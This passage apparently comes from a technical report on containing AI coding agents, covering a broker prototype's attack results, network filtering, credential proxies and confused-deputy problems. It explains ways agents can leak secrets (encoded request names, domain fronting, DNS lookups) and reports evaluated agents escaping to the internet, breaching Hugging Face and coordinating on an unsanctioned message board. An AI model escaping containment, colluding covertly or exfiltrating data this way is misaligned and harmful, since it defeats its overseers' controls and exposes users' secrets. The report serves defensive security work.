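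The comparison with the simpler designs also somewhat favors the prototype. Eleven attacks target the signing of requests or the handling of approvals, and the simpler designs protect neither. Without those eleven, 45 of 63 attacks would succeed against the allowlist with a command sandbox, and 2 of 63 against the prototype. The command sandbox in the test approximates commercial ones. It doesn't protect any particular files in the workspace, whereas Claude Code and Codex block writes to some of the riskiest files. Some of the 56 attacks that succeeded against the allowlist with a command sandbox would probably fail against the real products, but the gap is large and unlikely to disappear.

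### Which parts did the work

Commey also removed parts of the prototype to see which attacks would then succeed. Some of the 14 variations, and the version without the cell's sandbox, help show where the protection came from.

| Protection removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
| Sandbox around the agent | 10 |
| Path rules for started programs | 7 |
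| Checking the resolved file instead of the requested name | 5 |
| Binding approvals to the resolved object | 2 |

The broker gave little protection against an agent outside the cell. All ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded, including one in which the agent edited the approval records to approve its own commit. Mediation here depends on isolation, as the argument for a single checked exit implies.

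Requiring a reviewer's approval stopped the most attacks in this suite. An operator could deny requests that need approval outright, but then the agent couldn't finish some of its ordinary work. Checking the resolved file stopped fewer attacks, but it also determines whether the reviewer receives an accurate request.

The broker's step-by-step walk to a file and its ban on new processes each prevent, on their own, an attacker from swapping a folder between the check and the use. The attack succeeded in all ten trials with both protections removed, and in none of ten with either one in place.

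### Delay and flaws

An empty request to the broker took 4.0 ms. Most of that time went to saving a record to disk so that nobody could replay the request after a restart. The prototype added between 8.5 and 18.4 ms to the running time of the programs measured. Starting Python, for example, took 26.4 ms instead of 8.0 ms.

These delays are short compared with a call to a language model, but the broker handles one request at a time. A single agent could make about 200 small file reads per second, and several agents together about 300. A long-running program for one agent keeps the others waiting, so the design would need changes before a large team could share it.

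While building the tests and reviewing his code, Commey found eight flaws in his own system. Seven were of the very kind that he had set out to prevent. Besides the reused approvals, they included these:

- A script could fill an ordinary folder and then give it a protected name.
- A new file with unusual capital letters could escape a rule, although another tool would treat it as the protected file.
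- A carefully chosen file name could become part of the sandbox profile and weaken it.
- A program could read a protected file through a hard link that the broker itself would have caught.

The eighth was an ordinary bug that broke one of git's functions. Commey fixed all eight and added tests for them, and he also closed three gaps of other kinds. The fixes suggest that such flaws can be repaired once found. But Commey had left seven of them in 3,164 lines of trusted code, not counting the libraries it uses, even though he was looking for exactly this problem. He also reports that he kept finding new aliases as he extended the attack suite.

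The evidence comes from a prototype that one person built and tested on one small Python project. He used scripted attacks and didn't connect an existing coding agent or try to break Seatbelt itself. Some of the guarantees assume that nothing outside the system changes the workspace during a request, but a developer's open editor could easily change it. There is no Linux version. Linux's Landlock can permit a whole folder but can't exclude particular files inside it, so a port would need another way to protect the password file.

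### Programs that start other programs

A list of permitted commands can't control what an interpreter such as Python does, because a script can do the work of a forbidden command. But if the list leaves Python out, the agent can't run a Python project's tests. NVIDIA reports that attackers often get around allowlists by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one.

Restrictions that the kernel passes on to every child process work better, because they apply whatever the command is. In Commey's tests, 18 of the 21 attacks that involved running programs succeeded against the allowlist, and 12 still succeeded when the command sandbox was added. Those 12 succeeded partly because the sandbox let programs read the whole disk, and a new process inherits its parent's permissions as well as its limits.

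The prototype can safely allow Python because each program runs under a profile. When Commey removed the profile, the broker had to refuse interpreters, and the agent finished only 35 of the 46 ordinary operations.

The prototype also forbids the programs it starts from creating new processes. Otherwise, a script could leave a background process running that could change the workspace while the broker was checking a later request, which is the same timing problem as in Janus. The ban prevents this, but many ordinary tools rely on starting other programs. For example, a build tool starts a compiler, and a test runner may start several workers.

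Two of the three failed workflows show the drawback. One used a build that starts another process, and the other created a virtual environment, a private copy of Python for one project. The virtual environment also conflicted with the rules about files that other tools run. The third failed for a different reason. It used a git shortcut that commits edited files directly, and the broker refuses this because the files might change after the review.

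This limitation is partly due to macOS, where the broker has no simple way to make sure that every descendant of a program ends with the request, because a process can leave its group. Linux control groups can do this, so a Linux version might be able to allow builds. A microVM avoids the problem by enclosing all the agent's processes. They can start others freely, and shutting down the machine stops them all.

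For the bug fix, the prototype could let the agent edit the code, run simple tests and commit the result after a review. But the programs that the broker starts have no network access, so the package installer couldn't reach the registry and git couldn't push the branch. The developer would probably have to install the packages and push the branch.

### Workspace files that run later

The workspace files that Docker warns about give isolation a version of the gap between names and objects. A file that is harmless inside a microVM can become dangerous when a trusted tool outside, such as the developer's editor or git, acts on it.

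An attacker who plants such a file doesn't have to break the sandbox. Commey cites seven escapes that the security company Pillar Security published in July 2026, most of which worked by leaving a file for another tool to run. In his own evaluation, all eight attacks of this type succeeded against the allowlist and again with the command sandbox. The full prototype blocked three and held five for review.

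Protecting a few well-known folders isn't enough, because some tools ignore the folder's name. Git treats any folder as a repository if it contains the right files, and editors recognise virtual environments in a similar way. The prototype's rules therefore protect the files that make a folder recognisable, wherever they are. Commey acknowledges that the rules are still a list, so if a tool runs some other kind of file, they won't cover it until somebody adds it.

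NVIDIA warns that a harmful settings file in a repository can also affect everyone who copies the project. Plain text can be enough to cause harm, since many agents read project instructions when they start. Anthropic expects instructions planted in a workspace to be a growing problem, because an agent may load them in every later session.

A tool outside the boundary can reduce the risk by not reading or running a project's settings until the user has accepted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to work this way after reports that project settings had taken effect too early. It now advises developers to be as cautious about opening a project as they would be about a request from the internet. These precautions help with unfamiliar repositories, but a developer is likely to trust a project that their own agent has just edited.

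File rules can't cover the code the agent was asked to change, and a disposable copy only delays the problem until the developer accepts the changes. The developer can reduce the risk by first running the build and tests in another isolated environment.

### A fair test of both approaches

Commey has published his code, attacks and results, and anyone with a suitable Mac can repeat the experiment. Repeating it would confirm the figures but wouldn't show how many aliases he missed. To find that out, an outside team would have to write new attacks against a fixed version of the prototype without using his list.

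The team could spend equal time attacking the current Claude Code sandbox, the current Codex sandbox, and a microVM that works on a copy of the project. Each design should handle the same real projects, including some with large builds, and have access to the same information. After each session, a developer should open, build and commit the project with normal tools to catch files that run later. Real reviewers should judge the approval requests without knowing which are attacks.

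The most useful result would be a record of how each failure happened and how many tasks were finished. If attackers kept finding new names for files the broker was supposed to protect, while the microVM exposed nothing beyond its copy, designers should prefer to leave sensitive files out of the copy. If the broker withstood the new attacks and also supported ordinary builds, it would be a good choice for projects where the agent needs some access to sensitive files. If most of the damage came from files that ran after the session, better review and safer developer tools would matter more than the choice between a broker and a microVM.

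## Network access: blocking it, filtering destinations or inspecting requests

Checking a connection's destination reveals little about what the agent does there, much as a file path alone may not show which object it leads to. In the bug fix, the agent could connect to the same git host to fetch a library's source code or to upload the password file.

Designers can block an agent's network access, supply packages from an internal mirror, filter connections by domain, or decrypt and inspect each request. The first two are mostly isolation, the last is mediation, and domain filtering falls between them.

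### What a connection reveals

When an agent installs a package, the installer first looks up the registry's host name in the domain name system (DNS) to get an IP address. It then opens a TCP connection, the usual kind for web traffic, to that address and to a port number that indicates the type of service. Next, the installer and the server set up encryption using the TLS protocol. During this setup, the installer normally sends the registry's host name unencrypted to identify the site it is requesting.

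TLS encrypts the rest of the request, including the method (such as GET for a read or POST for an upload), the file path, the headers (which often contain a credential) and the body (which contains any uploaded data). A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can read only the address, port and host name, and measure how much data goes each way.

| Control | What the checker can read | Name lookups | Other kinds of traffic | What tends to break |
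|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, because no request leaves | None | None | Installing packages, reading documentation, pushing a branch |
| Internal package mirror | The whole request to the mirror | Internal names only | None | Packages the mirror lacks, and every other online service |
| Domain filter | Address, port, host name, volume and timing | Permitted names, if the resolver applies the policy | None, or by address and port | Sites missing from the list, and programs that can't use the proxy |
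| Decrypting proxy | All of these, plus method, path, headers and body | As for a domain filter | As for a domain filter | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate |

### No network, or only a mirror

A complete block on network access has to include name lookups. DNS passes a query to the server responsible for the domain, and whoever runs that server can read the requested name. A program could therefore send data out by putting it in the name, without connecting to anything. Vercel, which rents out hosted sandboxes, describes a mode in *Sandbox firewall* that blocks lookups along with all other traffic.

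Even a policy that blocks all network access can fail if the code that enforces it has a bug. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-66479*, a public vulnerability record, describes a flaw in early versions of Anthropic's sandbox runtime. When the policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network restriction, so the strictest setting could let traffic out. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16. Developers can easily forget to test a sandbox with no allowed domains, although the test is simple.

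An internal mirror lets an agent install packages without general internet access. The organisation keeps copies of packages on its own server, and the agent's environment connects only to that server. The mirror receives each request in full, so it can log which versions the agent installs and refuse unapproved ones. OpenAI used mirrors in its research environment to limit direct outside access and make installation more reliable.

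However, many mirrors download missing packages on demand. Such a mirror has the internet access that the agent lacks and acts on the agent's requests, so it can become a confused deputy. A mirror with a fixed set of packages avoids this, but the agent can install only what is already in it.

### How domain filters work

Docker gives each sandbox its own network and sends all outgoing TCP traffic through a proxy on the developer's computer, which applies the network policy. Some programs send their requests directly to the proxy. Docker intercepts connections from the others, so a program can't avoid the policy by ignoring the proxy settings. Name lookups go to a resolver that applies the same policy. Docker blocks ICMP, which the ping tool uses, and turns off UDP, which many video calls use, though users can enable UDP as an experimental feature with its own rules.

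Docker's *Local policy* offers three starting points. "Open" allows all TCP traffic. "Balanced" has a list of permitted destinations, including AI providers, package managers, code hosts and cloud services. "Locked Down" has no list, although add-ons called kits can add their own rules. Under the last two, Docker blocks requests to unlisted destinations and asks the developer whether to allow them.

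Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed domains. When a command first needs a new domain, Claude Code prompts the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If an administrator restricts the list to centrally approved domains, the proxy blocks all others without prompting.

This proxy decides by host name and doesn't decrypt the traffic. The program inside the sandbox supplies that name, so the proxy relies on information from the program it is meant to restrict. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns about domain fronting, where the visible name is on the list but the encrypted request goes to another site behind the same provider. Vercel, which has the same weakness by default, says that many providers reject mismatched requests. It recommends listing narrow host names whose servers don't host other people's sites.

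Traffic without TLS may not contain a host name. Vercel can't filter unencrypted web requests by domain, so a user who needs them has to allow a range of IP addresses. It does support encrypted Postgres connections, which need special handling because they switch to TLS only after opening. Modal, another seller of hosted sandboxes, has a stricter limit. According to its *Networking and security*, the domain list applies only to TLS on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Users can allow other traffic by address range.

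These address ranges can undo much of what the domain list achieves. In Vercel's product, a policy that allows an address range but no domains leaves name lookups unrestricted, even if the range covers only a private network. The filtering tool httpjail lets users write detailed rules about web requests but permits all name lookups by default, as Willison explains in *httpjail*. An agent that couldn't upload a file could still send out a secret by putting it in the names it looked up.

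Default network settings differ between products. Docker blocks unlisted destinations in a new sandbox unless the user has chosen "Open", and Anthropic's sandbox prompts the user about each new domain. Vercel and Modal let new sandboxes connect to the public internet. Their sandboxes run the agent's code on a separate machine, but don't prevent it from uploading data until the customer sets a policy.

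### Inspecting requests

To inspect an encrypted request, a proxy has to decrypt it, then encrypt it again for the real server. Programs normally treat this as an attack, so the designer has to make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. Modal's *Filter Sandbox HTTPS traffic with a proxy Sidecar* uses this method to allow one web address and block the rest. The method also prevents domain fronting, because the proxy can read which site the request is really for.

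Docker's *Policy concepts* explains how rules about hosts combine with rules about requests. If a policy allows a host, the agent can use any method and path on it except those a request rule denies. If the policy has only request rules for that host, the proxy refuses everything they don't match. It also blocks connections it can't inspect, including those it had to intercept because a program ignored the proxy settings. Such a program may therefore work under a host rule but fail under a request rule that permits its requests.

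Similar rules have a different effect in Vercel's firewall. A rule for one path applies some treatment, such as adding a credential, to requests for that path, but all other requests to the domain still go through. To restrict the domain to that path, the user has to add a final rule that rejects all other requests. Someone who copied a policy from Docker to Vercel could leave an entire service open to the agent while believing that it could use only one part.

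NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes how OpenShell checks the calling program as well as the destination. OpenShell permits a connection only if the same policy entry lists both. This could let a package installer contact the registry while blocking the test runner from it. The two are hard to separate in a Python project, because both normally run as Python. OpenShell also decrypts and checks requests to services that the policy marks as REST, a common style of web interface. If an entry names no protocol, OpenShell's proxy relays the traffic without reading it.

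Request rules can fix one weakness in the bug-fixing set-up, which is that a git host accepts uploads to every account it serves. When git pushes over HTTP, the request path includes the account and repository, so a rule can permit the developer's own repository and refuse the others. A rule can't limit the agent to new branches, because git puts the branch name in the request body, which neither Docker's rules nor Vercel's examine. If git connects through SSH instead, the request has no method or path, and the proxy can check only the host and port.

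Decryption also causes failures. In the forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a user reports that a documentation search failed because the tool didn't trust the proxy's certificate, although the agent's web search still worked. A deprecated version of Docker's sandbox commands let users exempt a host from decryption. That would get the tool working, but the proxy could no longer inspect the tool's requests to that host. A decrypting proxy can also read every credential and document that passes through it, which makes it a target for attackers, like OpenShell's supervisor.

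### An allowlist grants whole services

Each entry on a domain allowlist gives the agent access to every function of the service, as the upload from Claude Cowork showed. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing GitHub's domain gives access to all its content, including what users have uploaded. An agent allowed to reach GitHub to download a library can also read instructions a stranger has hidden there and upload the developer's files.

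Wildcards widen access further. Docker notes on another page that one pattern in its default list covers all Google APIs, including those for many services besides AI. It advises users to check the list and remove what they don't need.

In Cowork, the files had left through Anthropic's own API, in requests that used the attacker's valid key. Anthropic responded with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

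The fix keeps the API available to Cowork while blocking other people's accounts, but it depends on Anthropic issuing the tokens itself. A developer who allows somebody else's service may not be able to get a separate token for each sandbox, and would then need path rules or a proxy that adds the credential. The proxy's check also runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who gained full control of the machine could presumably tamper with it. Anthropic says the established isolation tools have been dependable, and that the part that failed in this case was the proxy it had written itself.

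Approval prompts can produce the same kind of grant. Once a Docker user approves a destination, the sandbox can use it until the user removes the rule. Claude Code users can allow a domain once or permanently. If a developer permanently approves a domain to finish one download, the approval also covers any later upload to it.

### OpenAI's containment remedies

A permitted service can also give an agent a route to destinations that aren't on the list. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the internet by exploiting an internal package service they were allowed to use. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if an agent can reach a shared service that offers another route.

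OpenAI's plan of August 2026 includes these containment measures:

- High-risk code from models has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers control the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines.
- Research systems can reach fewer outside destinations. High-risk work gets no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a cached service for specific tasks.
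- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces supporting services that agents can still reach.

Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, and to detect unusual traffic volumes or attempts to send data out. OpenAI lists all of these as changes it has made, but describes several as still in progress.

The second network layer helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. If each layer independently had a 1% chance of failing against an attack, both would fail in about one in 10,000 attacks. But if both layers permit the same package service, a flaw in that service can let an attack through both. Hardening the supporting services is therefore at least as important as adding the second layer.

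OpenAI had also meant to keep these agents fully separate from each other, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

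Agents in separate sandboxes can pass information through any shared service where one agent can leave something for another to find. This is Lampson's storage channel. Docker blocks direct traffic between sandboxes, but some sandboxes share a folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts for agents. The folder is read-only by default. If a user gives one sandbox write access, its agent can change the skills that agents in the other sandboxes load.

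Wijk and colleagues didn't assess OpenAI's remedies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Without such a review, the case for these measures depends on OpenAI's own account. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

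OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this claim in hindsight, when it already knew the signs of the incident. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

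### Data inside permitted traffic

Under either isolation or mediation, an agent can leak a secret if it can read the secret and send anything to a place that an attacker can observe, because it can encode the secret in what it sends. The bug-fixing agent can hide it in a commit message or the name of a requested package, much as Lampson's program could hide data in a bill. It can also use the timing of its requests as what Lampson calls a covert channel.

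A rule that allows reads and refuses writes can stop the agent from changing or deleting things on the service, but the agent can still send data out, because even a read request includes a path that the agent can choose.

A simple calculation shows how much a restricted channel can leak. If the agent can choose among *N* permitted requests, each choice carries at most log₂ *N* bits. At *r* requests per hour, the choices can leak at most

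*r* × log₂ *N* bits per hour,

apart from anything encoded in the timing. Suppose a registry offers a million packages, so that each request carries about 20 bits, and a proxy allows 60 requests per hour. A random key of 40 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols, contains 240 bits. The agent could send it in 12 requests, or 12 minutes. A one-gigabyte customer file contains 8 billion bits and would take about 760 years.

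Rate limits can therefore protect large collections of data but not passwords or keys. They can also interfere with ordinary work, because installing one project's dependencies may take hundreds of requests within a few minutes. The calculation also assumes that the agent can only choose from a list. A single push with free text or new files can carry far more than 20 bits, so a proxy would have to limit the size of requests as well as their number.

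Inspection can find a secret that the agent sends in plain form. This helps against simple attacks and careless agents, such as the one that included a customer's key in its findings. It works much less well against deliberate disguise, which got past Commey's prototype, or even ordinary compression, which could defeat Kairos. A proxy can also narrow the channel by refusing free text and accepting only a few fixed request forms, which reduces *N*. That suits a program that checks a server's status, but not an agent that writes code.

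The strongest measure is to separate the part of the system that reads secrets from the part that sends data out. Vercel suggests running the two at different times, much as Codex cloud does. The sandbox downloads the data it needs, then loses internet access before the untrusted code runs. Restoring access afterwards would make leaks possible again, unless the developer first discarded everything the untrusted code had written.

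A designer can also divide the work between an agent that reads web pages but has no private data and a second agent that has the data but no network access. Anthropic describes sub-agents that read untrusted content and return structured facts instead of raw text. This leaves less room for hidden instructions, though Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust the facts too much because they came from within the same system. Information must also flow only from the first agent to the second. If the agent with private data writes the questions, it can hide data in them, and the other agent may reveal that data in a web search.

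For the bug fix, a separate process with no access to the repository could download the package and its documentation, and the agent could then work offline. The task can't be split this way when an agent has to answer customers from private records, because the answers are supposed to contain some of those records. The designer can limit what leaks and who receives it, but can't guarantee that nothing will leak.

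### When filtering by destination is enough

A domain filter that allows a service gives the agent access to all of the service's functions, including those that work with other people's accounts, even if the agent's tasks need only some of them. This is good enough if none of the unneeded functions can do serious harm, whatever credential the agent finds or receives. A read-only mirror with fixed contents comes close to meeting this condition, but a git host does not.

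Logs of ordinary work can show which services agents need. Docker logs the requests it blocks and the hosts each sandbox contacts. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* tells developers to start with a restrictive list of allowed hosts, check this log when something fails, and add only what the project needs. This keeps the list short, but a log of hosts doesn't show whether a request was a download or an upload. To estimate *U*(*s*), researchers would need a decrypting proxy that records each request's method, path, account and size.

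Researchers could run the same agent on the same tasks under two policies that list the same services. One would filter only by domain, and the other would also restrict accounts and request types. Each workspace would contain a different marked secret. Attackers with their own accounts at the listed services would try to recover the secrets there. Checking what they recovered would catch disguised leaks that a search of the traffic for the secret could miss. The researchers would also count finished tasks, since request rules can break tools that work under a domain filter.

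Results should be reported separately for each service, because an average could hide one dangerous entry. A service with no leaks in 300 independent trials would have a leak rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of attack tested. If the stricter policy stopped leaks at the git host but made no difference at the package mirror, the designer could inspect requests to the git host and keep a plain domain rule for the mirror. If secrets still leaked under both policies, better request rules would be unlikely to help, and the designer would have to remove the agent's access to the secret or the network.

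## Credentials: withholding them or letting the agent use them unseen

To push its branch, the bug-fixing agent has to prove to the git host that the developer authorised the push, but it doesn't have to read the secret that proves this. A designer can give the agent the secret itself, a weaker token, a credential handle (a stand-in value that a proxy exchanges for the real secret) or no access at all.

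Many tools still use the secret itself. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access without a password. Services accept a fixed key from anyone who presents it, on any machine. In 2025, malicious versions of packages from Nx, a build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The packages ran AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

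Moving keys from files to environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, doesn't help much. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that these variables hold several services' secrets in one place, and that reading them leaves no trace in file-access logs.

### Four arrangements

| What the agent holds | What a hijacked agent can do during the session | What the attacker can do with the credential afterwards |
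|---|---|---|
| The user's long-lived secret | Anything the secret permits, and send out a copy | Use the copy from any machine until somebody revokes it |
| A short-lived, narrow token | Anything the token permits, and send out a copy | Use the copy until it expires |
| A credential handle | Anything the proxy accepts | Nothing, because only the proxy can exchange the handle |
| No access to the service | Nothing at the service, unless it finds another credential | Nothing |

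If a hijacked agent's token lets it create a new key or invite another account, the attacker can return after the token expires. A token that can only push to one repository is therefore much safer than an administrator's token with the same lifetime. Even an agent with no credentials can leave harmful code for the developer to push.

Giving a token a short lifetime achieves little if the agent can renew it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns about refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new tokens. An agent that holds a refresh token effectively has a long-lived secret. Azure SRE Agent saved a refresh token when it logged itself back in to GitHub.

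Thakker also recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it. One way is to make the client prove with every request that it holds a matching private key. An attacker who steals the token then can't use it elsewhere without the key, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it during the session. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, OAuth confirms that a token is valid and has the right permissions, but doesn't prevent an attacker's text from directing the agent to the wrong target.

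### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and let it write there to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

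Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made and rejects them all. It couldn't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A list of sensitive files would have needed an update whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The underlying problem was that the compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to specify to the operating system which to use. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

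Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it and so could not supply one.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let *U* be the user, *D* the deputy, *o* an object and *r* a right, such as writing. *D* is a confused deputy when

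(*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*), (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*), and *D* exercises *r* on *o* as a consequence of *U*'s request,

where Priv lists what each party may do. An agent is the deputy when it follows a stranger's web page. A credential proxy can also become one, with the agent in the role of Hardy's user.

### When the proxy becomes the deputy

Suppose a proxy adds the developer's token to every request that the sandbox sends to the git host. A hijacked agent can't read the token, but it can ask the git host to delete a branch, and the proxy will authenticate the request. Thakker calls such a proxy "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a safer proxy, used in a healthcare deployment, that limits the destination, rate and size of requests. The paper reports that an attacker who takes over an agent there gets access to the proxy but not the keys.

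The problem also arises when processes in Docker's sandbox request signatures from the developer's SSH agent, the program that holds the login keys. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) reject this arrangement for their prototype broker because its misuse is hard to limit. Their broker runs the remote command itself. Each permission specifies the server, the account and the beginning of the command, and the broker checks the server's identity before connecting. For web requests, the broker restricts the method, host, path and structure of the body. Tools that expect a forwarded SSH agent have to be changed to work with the broker.

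A proxy must also identify who is making each request. On a developer's machine, a hostile install script could contact the proxy just as the agent does. Ganesan's proposed authenticator would refuse requests from any process it hadn't launched or whose parent it hadn't launched, though he concedes that some operating systems can't establish this reliably. CapSeal gets the caller's identity from the operating system and ties each permission to one session.

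### One push through Microsoft's proxy

Microsoft limits each handle in Azure SRE Agent to one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. If this agent had to push the bug fix, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agent runs git in its microVM. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle.
2. Git sends its request with the handle. The request can leave the microVM only through the outside proxy.
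3. The proxy checks that the tool call is still active, the destination and operation are the approved ones, and nobody has already used the handle.
4. If all the checks pass, the proxy puts a short-lived token in the request and forwards it.
5. The git host accepts the push, and the handle stops working.

Each restriction blocks a different misuse. A handle from an earlier push won't work for a later tool call. The destination check rejects attempts to use the handle for another repository or a public text snippet, and the operation check rejects attempts to change the repository's settings. Copying the handle doesn't help the agent, because it works only at the proxy and only once.

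The handle is close to Hardy's capability because it identifies a target and permits one action there. But the agent can request a new handle for each push, so the one-use limit doesn't restrict the number of pushes. The four checks also don't show whether a commit contains the production password.

Microsoft says a handle can permit a push to one branch, but doesn't explain how the proxy enforces this. The proxy would have to read the request body, which contains the branch name, or rely on the git host to refuse pushes to other branches. Thakker recommends setting branch protection at the git host, where it still works if the agent gets around its own policy.

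### Docker, Nono and Cowork

| Product | What the agent's environment holds | Where the proxy or service accepts it | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | A handle | One destination, for one operation | After one use |
| Docker | A fixed placeholder | All domains listed for the service | When the user removes the secret or the sandbox |
| Nono | A stand-in for each tool call | The services approved for that call | When the call ends |
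| Claude Cowork | A real token with reduced permissions | Anthropic's API | With the session, or earlier if revoked |

Docker's design relies more on a request's destination than on the placeholder. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that a proxy on the developer's computer looks up the secret for the requested service and overwrites the authentication header. For GitHub, it does this on six domains, including the one for sharing text snippets. The agent can do anything the token permits on those domains, but the developer can limit this by storing a narrow token or adding request rules. Stored service secrets are also available to every new sandbox by default, though users can restrict each secret to a single sandbox.

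Overwriting the header could help against attacks like the one on Cowork, in which the agent uploaded files with the attacker's key. If the user has stored a key for the service and the attacker's key is in the header that Docker overwrites, the upload should go to the user's account instead.

Docker also allows exceptions that weaken the protection. Add-on kits can let real login tokens into the sandbox, and a third-party agent that logs in from inside the sandbox stores its token there. An experimental feature replaces a placeholder with the real key anywhere in a request to an approved host. This helps with services that expect a key in the request body, but a service that returns part of the request could send the real key back to the agent unless the proxy filters responses. CapSeal's broker removes credentials from responses for this reason.

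Nono is an open-source sandbox that uses Landlock or Seatbelt on the developer's machine. In Help Net Security's *Nono*, co-creator Luke Hinds says that a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real secret from a keychain or password manager and adds it only to requests to an approved service. Because each tool call has its own permissions, a developer could give the package installer a registry credential and the test runner none. Hinds doesn't describe limiting a credential to one operation or one use within a call.

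Cowork's virtual machine holds a real, short-lived session token rather than a handle. Anthropic can have the token revoked without revoking the user's access. Anthropic doesn't mention tying the token to the virtual machine, so if a hijacked agent copied it, the copy might work elsewhere until the token was revoked.

### Agents that several people share

A proxy can check the destination and operation correctly and still act for someone who isn't authorized to make the request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who isn't allowed to see the personnel database and asks a shared agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the database for its administrative work. If it answers, it uses that access to give the employee data they aren't allowed to see.

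Thakker's solution is to give the agent its own identity and attach the requester's identity to each request. The service then permits only what both may do:

Priv(request) = Priv(agent) ∩ Priv(requester).

Microsoft applies a similar rule in Azure SRE Agent, where the requester's role also determines which credentials the proxy may use. Someone with the reader role can observe the agent but not direct it, while an operator can manage shared tools but can't approve high-privilege actions.

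This rule doesn't protect requesters who have more authority than the task needs. If a personnel manager asks for a summary of a document that contains hidden instructions, the agent could follow those instructions and read the salaries, because both it and the manager are allowed to. LangChain's *sandbox auth proxy* lets a developer either pass on all the caller's delegable permissions or list specific ones. A list that left out the personnel database would prevent this misuse, but somebody has to know in advance what the task requires.

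Agents can also lose these limits when they pass work to each other. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without saying that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment.

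*DelegateGuard* (2026) addresses this by recording the user's grant, including its purpose, permitted operations and destinations. Each delegation can narrow the grant but not widen it, so the finance agent would inherit the read-only limit. Withdrawing a grant also has to affect work in progress. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a check at the start of a task isn't enough, and that delegated agents can keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor.

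### Secrets that arrive as data

Handles protect only the credentials that the platform manages. The platform doesn't manage the production password in the bug-fix repository, so the agent can read it like any other text. Commands can also return secrets. For example, Microsoft notes that Azure's command-line tool can legitimately retrieve a key or a database connection string.

A model that has read a secret can repeat it much later. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads credentials to fix a database connection, then copies them into an onboarding document later in the same conversation. Another agent can also get the credentials from saved state, or an agent asked to explain a log can repeat the credentials it contains.

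*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports a test in which Codex with GPT-5.5 had to build a web page of stock charts. The agent's instructions for making charts had been altered to describe a local file of secrets as information that belonged with the export. The agent put a username and password from the file into a hidden part of the page, where anyone who received the page could find them.

Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model reads it, but doesn't report how many secrets the filter catches or how much useful text it removes. Because the filter sits between the tools and the model, a program in the microVM may still be able to read the secret and send it to a permitted destination. For the bug fix, removing the password file from the workspace would be more reliable.

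### Protocols, permissions and logs

To use a handle, a proxy has to put the real credential where the service accepts it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that Corvic's credential vault put an API key in a header, but the service required it as a parameter in the web address and refused the request. Nono's proxy avoids this particular problem by supporting several positions, including headers, web addresses and parameters, according to Nono's *reverse.rs*.

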